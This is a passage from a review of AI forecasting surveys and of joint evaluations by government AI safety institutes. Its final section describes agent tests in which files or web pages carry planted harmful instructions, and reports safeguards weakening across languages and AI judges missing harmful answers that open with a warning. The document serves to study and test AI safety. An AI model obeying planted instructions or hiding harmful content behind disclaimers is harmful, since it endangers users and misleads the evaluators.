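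A programming forecast was less accurate. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on the hard problems of a coding benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and one more or one fewer would have changed its score by almost seven percentage points. Some panelists had expected faster progress than the median expert did, and a quarter of superforecasters had predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

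Experts were more divided about mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000. A quarter of experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came in November 2026.

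These misses are all in the same direction as the tournament's errors on AI benchmarks. They involve programming and mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest, so they are weaker evidence about the accuracy of LEAP's adoption forecasts. For example, the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and rapid progress on benchmarks does not show that this forecast is too low.

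### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Many of the newer questions ask for conditional forecasts, which estimate a probability or quantity assuming a stated event occurs. LEAP uses scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at most mental and physical tasks.

Wave 9 (May and June 2026) covered risks, and Wave 10 (June and July 2026) covered benefits. The table combines median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Here, "AI catastrophe" means one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

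| | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

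Experts expect rapid AI progress to bring more danger and better health, but not to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and no group's median forecast rose above 6.1 in any scenario.

The gap between two columns may not be due to faster AI alone, because panelists may also have considered other changes that might accompany rapid progress, such as looser regulation or more rivalry between countries. At most one scenario will come true, so nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the others.

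The catastrophe figures depend on who answers as well as on the scenario. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12% without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts put it at 10% even when assuming rapid progress. LEAP recruited from a wider range of fields, and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, which may explain part of the difference. The questions and dates also differed.

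Another question in Wave 9 had a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought such an event was more likely than not by the end of 2050, giving it a 62% and a 70% chance respectively. The median member of the public gave it a 35% chance.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend heavily on the resolution criteria. On another question, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Anyone who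 had forecast that governments would soon step in was right about the general trend, but the question remains open.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or about the economy

Two people who expect different rates of economic growth in 2050 may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used conditional forecasts to separate these two sources of disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours on average to complete the survey.

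Participants forecast the American economy twice, once with everything considered and once assuming that AI reaches a given scenario by 2030. They also estimated the probability of each scenario. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth for 2045 to 2049.

| | Everything considered | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
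|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues decomposed the variance in the forecasts and concluded that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they expect different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Consistent with this, the economists' forecasts for growth up to 2030 did not move closer together when they all assumed rapid AI progress. The 10th to 90th percentile range of their pooled forecast was 0.7% to 4.6% when they considered all scenarios, and 1.2% to 6.4% under the rapid scenario, which is about a third wider. These ranges include each economist's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between economists. Differences within each group of participants were also larger than differences between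 the groups.

The economists' medians help to show why. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to their growth forecast, so an economist who raised the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would expect only about 0.4 points more growth. Yet under the rapid scenario, the median economist's range for growth in 2045 to 2049 runs from 1% to 7%.

This result contradicts Cunningham's argument that forecasters largely share the same economic logic and differ over whether transformative AI will arrive. But the two positions may be closer than they look. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and participants were free to assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay its use. Disagreement about how quickly businesses adopt AI therefore counts as disagreement about economic effects. So do different expectations about AI between 2030 and 2050, because the scenarios stop in 2030.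 The survey does show that most of the disagreement about 2050 would remain even if forecasters agreed on AI capabilities in 2030.

Economists expected rapid AI progress to bring large changes, but thought most would have historical parallels. They forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, or some 10 million lost jobs.

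The median expert in LEAP's Wave 10 expected growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The comparison is rough, but this is closer to the forecasts of the AI experts in the economic survey than to those of the economists. The Forecasting Research Institute was involved in both projects, which also share several organisers and use similar scenarios, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated teams.

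### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a different team (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to compare AI risks with one another. The Delphi study had rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to civilisation that is hard to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for a business-as-usual future, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and for a future in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

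With business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. It was at least 5% for all 24. The table shows four of the risks that experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
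|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are much higher than the tournament's, where AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, mainly because the definitions differ. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, while a financial loss of a little over $100 billion is enough here. Saeri and colleagues had set the financial threshold at $10 billion in a pilot, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

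Different definitions may not fully explain the gap between the two panels' estimates. In LEAP's Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a quarter of that by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave more than 20% to a single category of risk, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Its experts could also count harm to democracy or privacy, and harm that builds up gradually without any one event. They may also have been more worried to begin with, because each rated only risks within their own expertise, and people who specialise in a danger may take it more seriously than others do.

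The results also depend on the type of average used. Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas LEAP mostly reports medians. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 2%. The Delphi experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so a few high answers could have raised the estimates for several risks above 10%. The estimate for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes values below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference point for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it.

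The count of 18 also doesn't measure the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. Nobody asked the experts to estimate that chance, and the risks overlap. For example, an AI model that helps design a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The fall from 18 risks to five is also hard to interpret because experts received only a brief description of the pragmatic measures. One may have imagined mild reporting rules and another strict licensing. They did agree on the direction, since the average severity fell for every risk.

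The ranking is more reliable in its broad outline than in its exact order. The five most severe risks were nearly tied, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. When all the experts named the three risks that most concerned them, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5%. Both also ranked near the top by severity, but excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth by severity.

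Experts agreed more clearly on who is vulnerable and who should act. They rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Even on these questions, they agreed mainly about the extremes. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the study's test for consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

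### When the summary changes and the data do not

Readers usually learn about these results from a headline or a blog post. Two disputes about LEAP, neither of them over the numbers, show how much these accounts can differ from the original results.

The original LEAP report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the organisers had asked a different question, which was what percentage of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of that share is 16% (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 10), which is higher than the chance she gives to rapid progress. After criticism on an online forum, the institute changed the text to describe a share of panelists. It is still unclear which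 question respondents thought they were answering.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress and might pull answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's organisers, replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

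The other dispute concerned ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems' forecasts with a superforecaster baseline from 2024. In Wave 5, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In a February 2026 blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that this description misrepresented them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but it based its objection on the institute's full report.

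According to that report, many forecasters doubted that beating the baseline would mean much. Some pointed out that AI systems now answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, and that many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. Others noted that so many systems take the test that one might pass by luck. A superforecaster could therefore expect AI to win early because the test was easy. The blog post mentioned that the milestone's significance was disputed but left out these reasons, so although "bullish" described the dates correctly, it was a poor description of the opinions behind them.

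AI then improved faster than the dates suggested. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). This falls slightly short of the clear win that the question required. Another contest avoids the old baseline by having people and AI systems compete directly. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. A team of all 274 bots trailed by about 12 points, so parity holds only for the best systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

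## How the wording of a question changes forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI also depend on how organisers phrase their questions. They can ask for the year by which AI has an even chance of matching human workers, or for the chance that it will match them within 20 years. These are two formats for one question, so a consistent person's answers should match. Writing "every occupation" instead of "every task" changes the definition of the event, and adding "assuming no war interrupts research" makes the forecast conditional. People can reasonably answer differently when the definition or the condition changes, but a difference caused by the format alone is a framing effect.

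### Tasks and occupations

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 round and the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Randomly chosen groups of respondents received different versions of many questions.

One version of the question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked about "full automation of labour", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

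The table shows when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 10% and 50%.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. The date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all the work was 69 years later for occupations than for tasks. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap is also larger than the change in either date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period of rapid progress in which ChatGPT was released. The date for tasks moved 13 years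 earlier, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well lead people to choose a later date for all occupations.

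The other difference is that only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-analysed the 2023 data and found that, under the original method, the forecast for tasks reaches 80% in 2110. If the condition alone explained why the forecast for occupations reaches only about 50% by then, researchers would have to see nearly a 40% chance that some disruption prevents full automation by 2110 (0.8 × 0.62 ≈ 0.5). That seems too high for the condition to be the main cause.

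Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks, and one gave both.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, and AI solved such a problem in 2026. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025, according to its *FAQ*.

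Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey on policy favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents chose slower progress, but they were asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A person could prefer the current pace on that question and still support slowing the few most advanced projects, so the two figures do not show how far opinion has moved.

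### Dates and probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the question format. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within certain numbers of years. For the tasks question, forecasts from the 875 people who gave years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and forecasts from the 837 who gave probabilities reached it after 34. The probability format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

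Adamczewski's table of unprocessed median answers from 2023 shows both effects together:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

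Researchers asked for dates gave a median of 20 years for an even chance of automating every task, but those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of only 30% within 20 years. Changing the definition had a larger effect, cutting the median 20-year probability from 30% to 2%.

The format affected forecasts for simpler events too. About 85% of the researchers who gave dates thought there would be at least an even chance of machines being able to replace retail salespeople within 20 years. But when other researchers were asked for the probability of this within 20 years, their median answer was just 50%. This may be because asking for a date implies that the event will happen, which makes it harder to express doubt.

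Wording can also make experts seem to disagree more than they do. When Adamczewski combined both definitions and both formats, the middle half of the forecasts for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. Some of that spread reflects differences between the questions rather than between the people answering them. But much of the disagreement is real. Among researchers who answered the same question, about the chance of automating every task within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

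### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect from the answer format when it asked members of the public about extinction. It first surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of known probabilities and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming American president (1 in 10 million).

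| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The question's format changes whether the public or the tournament's superforecasters look more worried. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. The public's estimate is about five times that figure with the first method and less than 1/100,000 of it with the second.

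The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed separating the two by showing one group the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group odds for fairly common events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. If the low estimates came from the examples, only the first group would give them.

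AI researchers usually put the chance of an outcome like extinction at about 5%, but this would mean little if they were only trying to express a tiny number. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, gives several reasons to doubt that they were. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many researchers gave answers of 10% or more, which are hard to read as attempts at a tiny number. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

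The first of these arguments assumes that respondents have a number in mind and round it. Some may have only a vague sense that extinction is possible but unlikely, which they could express as either "5%" or "1 in a million". The third argument is weaker than it looks. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think about AI risk because they already worry about it. The high answers are better evidence, though they do not show that the researchers who chose 5% meant it precisely.

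Grace also points out that she knows of only one study that has found the effect, and that even if it is real, the lower numbers may not be more accurate. A list full of very rare events could pull answers down, just as a 0-to-100 scale could pull them up. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

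### How much expertise helps

Question format clearly affects AI researchers' forecasts, since the choice between dates and probabilities doubled their estimated wait for machines that can do every task. Some also had trouble with the questions. About 200 of the 2,752 researchers who answered questions about dates in 2023 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, but the probability that an event has happened by a given year cannot be lower for a later year. AI Impacts excluded those answers.

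The best available evidence on how wording affects superforecasters concerns definitions. Their forecasts for advanced AI, both in the tournament and after it, depended heavily on how it was defined. These forecasts may still be consistent with each other, because some definitions are harder to meet than others.

Asking for odds may well affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, as an institute employee expected, but the effect could still be large. Even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would divide an estimate by about 600, turning the superforecasters' 0.38% into roughly 0.0006%.

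### Answers that hardly changed

Some judgments survived rewording. In 2023, AI Impacts gave each researcher one of three questions about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
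| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second question, which asks only about loss of control, should have the lower probability. But its median was twice as high. The medians exaggerate the difference between the answers because many people answer with round numbers. When the share answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, the median can jump from 5% to 10% even though few people have answered differently.

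Nearly all respondents also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. The median was again 5%, so the condition made little difference. That would make sense if most researchers expect such machines to exist eventually. However, all four questions asked for percentages, so their similar results do not resolve the objection about "1 in X".

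Opinions on safety research were also stable across wordings. AI Impacts asked 1,329 researchers whether society should give safety research more priority. For half of them, it added work on biased AI to the list of examples of such research. The addition had no detectable effect on the answers (p = 0.56), and 70% of all respondents wanted more priority.

Wording sometimes affects how forecasts change over time less than it affects the forecast dates. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts of human-level AI moved earlier under both definitions, one based on tasks and the other on occupations. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 26 years later, though fewer than 100 people answered the occupations question in 2016.

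### What current AGI dates refer to

Recent forecasts for AGI range from about 2030 to 2050, and their definitions differ in several ways. The table compares them with the 2023 survey.

| Forecast | Date with even odds | What AI must do | Other requirements or assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three authors of *AI 2027* (2025) | 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Virtually everything that top human performers can do | Faster and cheaper than people |
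| Metaculus, a forecasting website (2025) | 2031 | Qualify as the first "general AI system" | Someone has built, tested and publicly announced it |
| LEAP experts (2026) | 2050 | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | On sale for at most five times the cost of human labour; most panelists agree; assumes this happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks (2023) | 2047 | Every task | Cheaper than people; assumes no major disruption to science |
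| AI Impacts, occupations (2023) | 2116 | Every occupation | Cheaper than people |

Definitions do not seem to explain most of the differences between forecasts, because the most demanding definitions often do not have the latest dates. LEAP's definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition based on tasks, since it leaves out physical work, allows AI to fail on a tenth of tasks and lets it cost more than people. LEAP's experts also answered after about two and a half more years of rapid progress, yet their date is three years later. *AI 2027* uses a demanding definition but gives some of the earliest dates. In these cases, the forecasters probably differ mainly in what they believe about AI.

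Wording could explain more of the 19-year gap between the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts. The question format is unlikely to be why LEAP's forecast is later, because LEAP asked for dates, and asking for dates produced earlier forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys. The definition is a more likely cause, because a laboratory could announce a general AI system years before anyone sells one at an acceptable price and most of a large panel agrees that it qualifies.

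In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks lengthened the wait from 24 years to 93, nearly fourfold. As a rough upper guide, a fourfold increase would move Metaculus's date, which was six years away in 2025, to 2049, almost the same as LEAP's date. A difference in definitions could therefore account for the whole gap, but nothing shows that it does, since the two groups also consist of different people. LEAP's date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, and allowing for the chance that it does not would make the date later and widen the gap.

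Even one person's dates are hard to compare. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, once had a median date for AGI of around 2031, but his date in the table is 2035. He may have changed his mind, or the 2035 forecast, which was for "strong AGI", may have set a harder target. Randomly assigning the LEAP and Metaculus questions to members of a single panel would show most clearly how much definitions matter.

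Short-term accuracy gives little basis for choosing between forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence. Epoch AI found that people who expected it by 2030 forecast AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

### Remedies

AI Impacts asks the same question in several ways, which reveals a framing effect but does not remove it. Adamczewski combines all the answers, giving equal weight to those about tasks and those about occupations. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting 2048 and 2103 together, because a single year doesn't show the uncertainty or the effect of wording.

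A combined figure makes it harder for readers to pick the date they prefer. But if respondents understood tasks and occupations as different things, the combined date of 2073 doesn't correspond to any question they were asked. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the definitions is an improvement, but much more confident about showing the range of individual answers. AI Impacts already combines the two question formats, which also give very different dates, and this gives his approach some support.

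To avoid confusion, AI Impacts asks each person either for the year by which an event reaches a given probability or for its probability by a given year, but not both. A researcher who gives a 50% chance within 20 years therefore never has to reconcile that answer with a 30% chance over the same period. Organisers could ask both questions, show people their two answers and let them revise. They would need to keep the first answers, since the revised ones might only reflect a wish to appear consistent.

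Reference odds clearly change answers, but nobody has shown that they make forecasts of extinction more accurate. Researchers could test them on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from particular accidents, to see which question format produces more accurate answers. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its research plans, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

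Stating the condition explicitly helps when people would otherwise make different assumptions. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how AI progress would affect society under several hypothetical scenarios. Trial interviews can also reveal unstated assumptions. AI Impacts asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to learn how they understood each question.

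Fixed resolution rules define the event in advance, but they can change what people are forecasting. Under LEAP's rule for AGI, panelists predict when most of the panel will agree that it exists, which may be later than when a system first meets the definition. A short summary can also omit details of a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's article on the AGI forecast sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional in its main text, but a footnote refers to "the top human performance". Anyone quoting the date should therefore include the full definition.

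## Safety tests run jointly by several institutions

Safety testers also ask questions, but of an AI model instead of a person, and the score can depend on how they ask. Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, and a network of these institutes has run three joint exercises. In most of the work, one institute ran the tests, and the others translated prompts or graded and analysed the results. This arrangement can't measure how much a safety result depends on who does the testing, because that requires separate teams to repeat the same test.

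| Part of the exercise | Who ran the tests | What the results can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot (November 2024), mathematics and reading | The American, British and Singaporean institutes, separately | Teams |
| Pilot, fourteen languages | The American institute | Languages |
| Second exercise (February 2025), ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Languages; AI and human graders |
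| Second exercise, cybersecurity | Britain | Languages |
| Third exercise (July 2025), fraud and leaks by AI agents | Singapore | Languages; AI and human graders |
| Third exercise, cybersecurity | Britain, the European Union and Australia, each varying different settings | Test settings |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported the scores each institute obtained on school mathematics problems and on a reading test. Some of the reading questions are unanswerable, which shows how readily a model invents answers. The reading score, F1, combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

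| | Singapore | Britain | United States | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first results (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 6.5 |
| Mathematics, after the teams compared code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 1.6 |
| Reading (F1) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 9.4 |

The gap in mathematics scores was unintentional. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet their first scores were the furthest apart. When the teams compared code and logs, they traced the differences to limits on response length and to how their programs extracted the final answer. The model's error rate in Singapore's test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the errors first recorded there came from the test rather than the model.

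The gap in reading scores came from deliberate differences in method. The American team gave detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and the Singaporean team added four worked examples. The British and American teams reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but their scores differed by 9.4 points. Like the standard errors in the finance study, each margin covered only the uncertainty within one team's method.

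Both reading scores could be right, because one team was in effect measuring how the model performs with ordinary instructions, and the other how well it can perform after someone has worked on the prompt. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help a determined criminal needs the second measurement.

Three teams, one model and two easy tests are too few to show how much safety results usually vary. The teams also met every week, which probably made their methods more alike than if they had worked alone. Still, the pilot is the only part of the three exercises with published scores from several institutes for the same test.

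### Ten languages through one pipeline

After the pilot, the network standardised its methods. For the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, members agreed on the prompts in advance and Britain ran all the tests. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved members time they would have spent reconciling their results. Standardising also removed the differences in method that the pilot had uncovered, so nobody can tell whether another institute would have reached the same scores by its own method.

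In the language part, Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Another model, used as an AI judge, marked each response as acceptable or not. The participating institutes then had people grade the responses in the languages they knew. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), gives average acceptability rates of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

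Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups. This was a narrow form of repetition because they used the same prompts and settings. The report's findings do not compare these runs with Singapore's, so they do not measure how much the results varied.

The human grading was less uniform than the testing. Only one person graded the Farsi responses, and only one graded the Telugu responses, so a gap between languages could partly reflect a strict or lenient grader. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses. But four Korean reviewers disagreed considerably about several responses, and some reviewers changed their minds on a second reading. The French and English responses to one question had similar content, but only the French grader thought the details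 were specific enough to act on.

Local law can also change what a prompt tests. One prompt about copyright infringement used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese grader, who worked in Canada, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016.

### Agents, fraud and leaked information

The third exercise tested AI agents with access to tools. The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, in January 2026, six months after the first results.

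Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful, and an agent passed by refusing. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a planted harmful instruction, which it had to ignore. The rest were harmless but vague or easy to mishandle, so the agent had to complete them safely or ask for clarification.

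| | Lowest pass rate in any language | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, closed model | 33% | 57% | 46% |
| Smaller, open model | 14% | 35% | 23% |

These figures come from a single run for each model and language, and are weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026. They also reflect competence as well as safety. An agent failed a harmless task if it could not work the tools, which happened in about 30% of such tasks in English. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, particularly on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team suspected the models were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

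Even with this shared pipeline, the institutes sometimes reported different figures for the same result. The larger model's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian chapter, 59.5% in the Korean one and 60% in the French one. The report does not explain the difference, but graders could mark a task as impossible to assess, so the chapters may have counted different tasks.

### AI judges and human graders

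In the second exercise, the AI judge disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. The highest rates were 18.9% for Japanese and 15.0% for Telugu. Disagreement was more common in the third exercise, which used two judges. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the average disagreement at about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Across languages, the rates ranged from 15% to 36% for the first judge and from 23% to 41% for the second.

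Agents are probably harder to grade, because a judge has to follow a whole series of actions. But the grading procedure also changed. In the second exercise, the human graders could see the AI judge's verdict, which may have pulled their answers towards it. In the third, the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet, so some of the increase may come from more independent human grading. The models, tasks and languages also differed between the two exercises.

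An AI judge can agree with people on most responses and still miss many of the harmful ones. In the second exercise, the Japanese team examined 400 responses from one model. The AI judge disagreed with people on just 10% of them, but it caught only 41 of the 81 that people judged unacceptable. For the other model, it missed 19 of 30 unacceptable responses. AI judges often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

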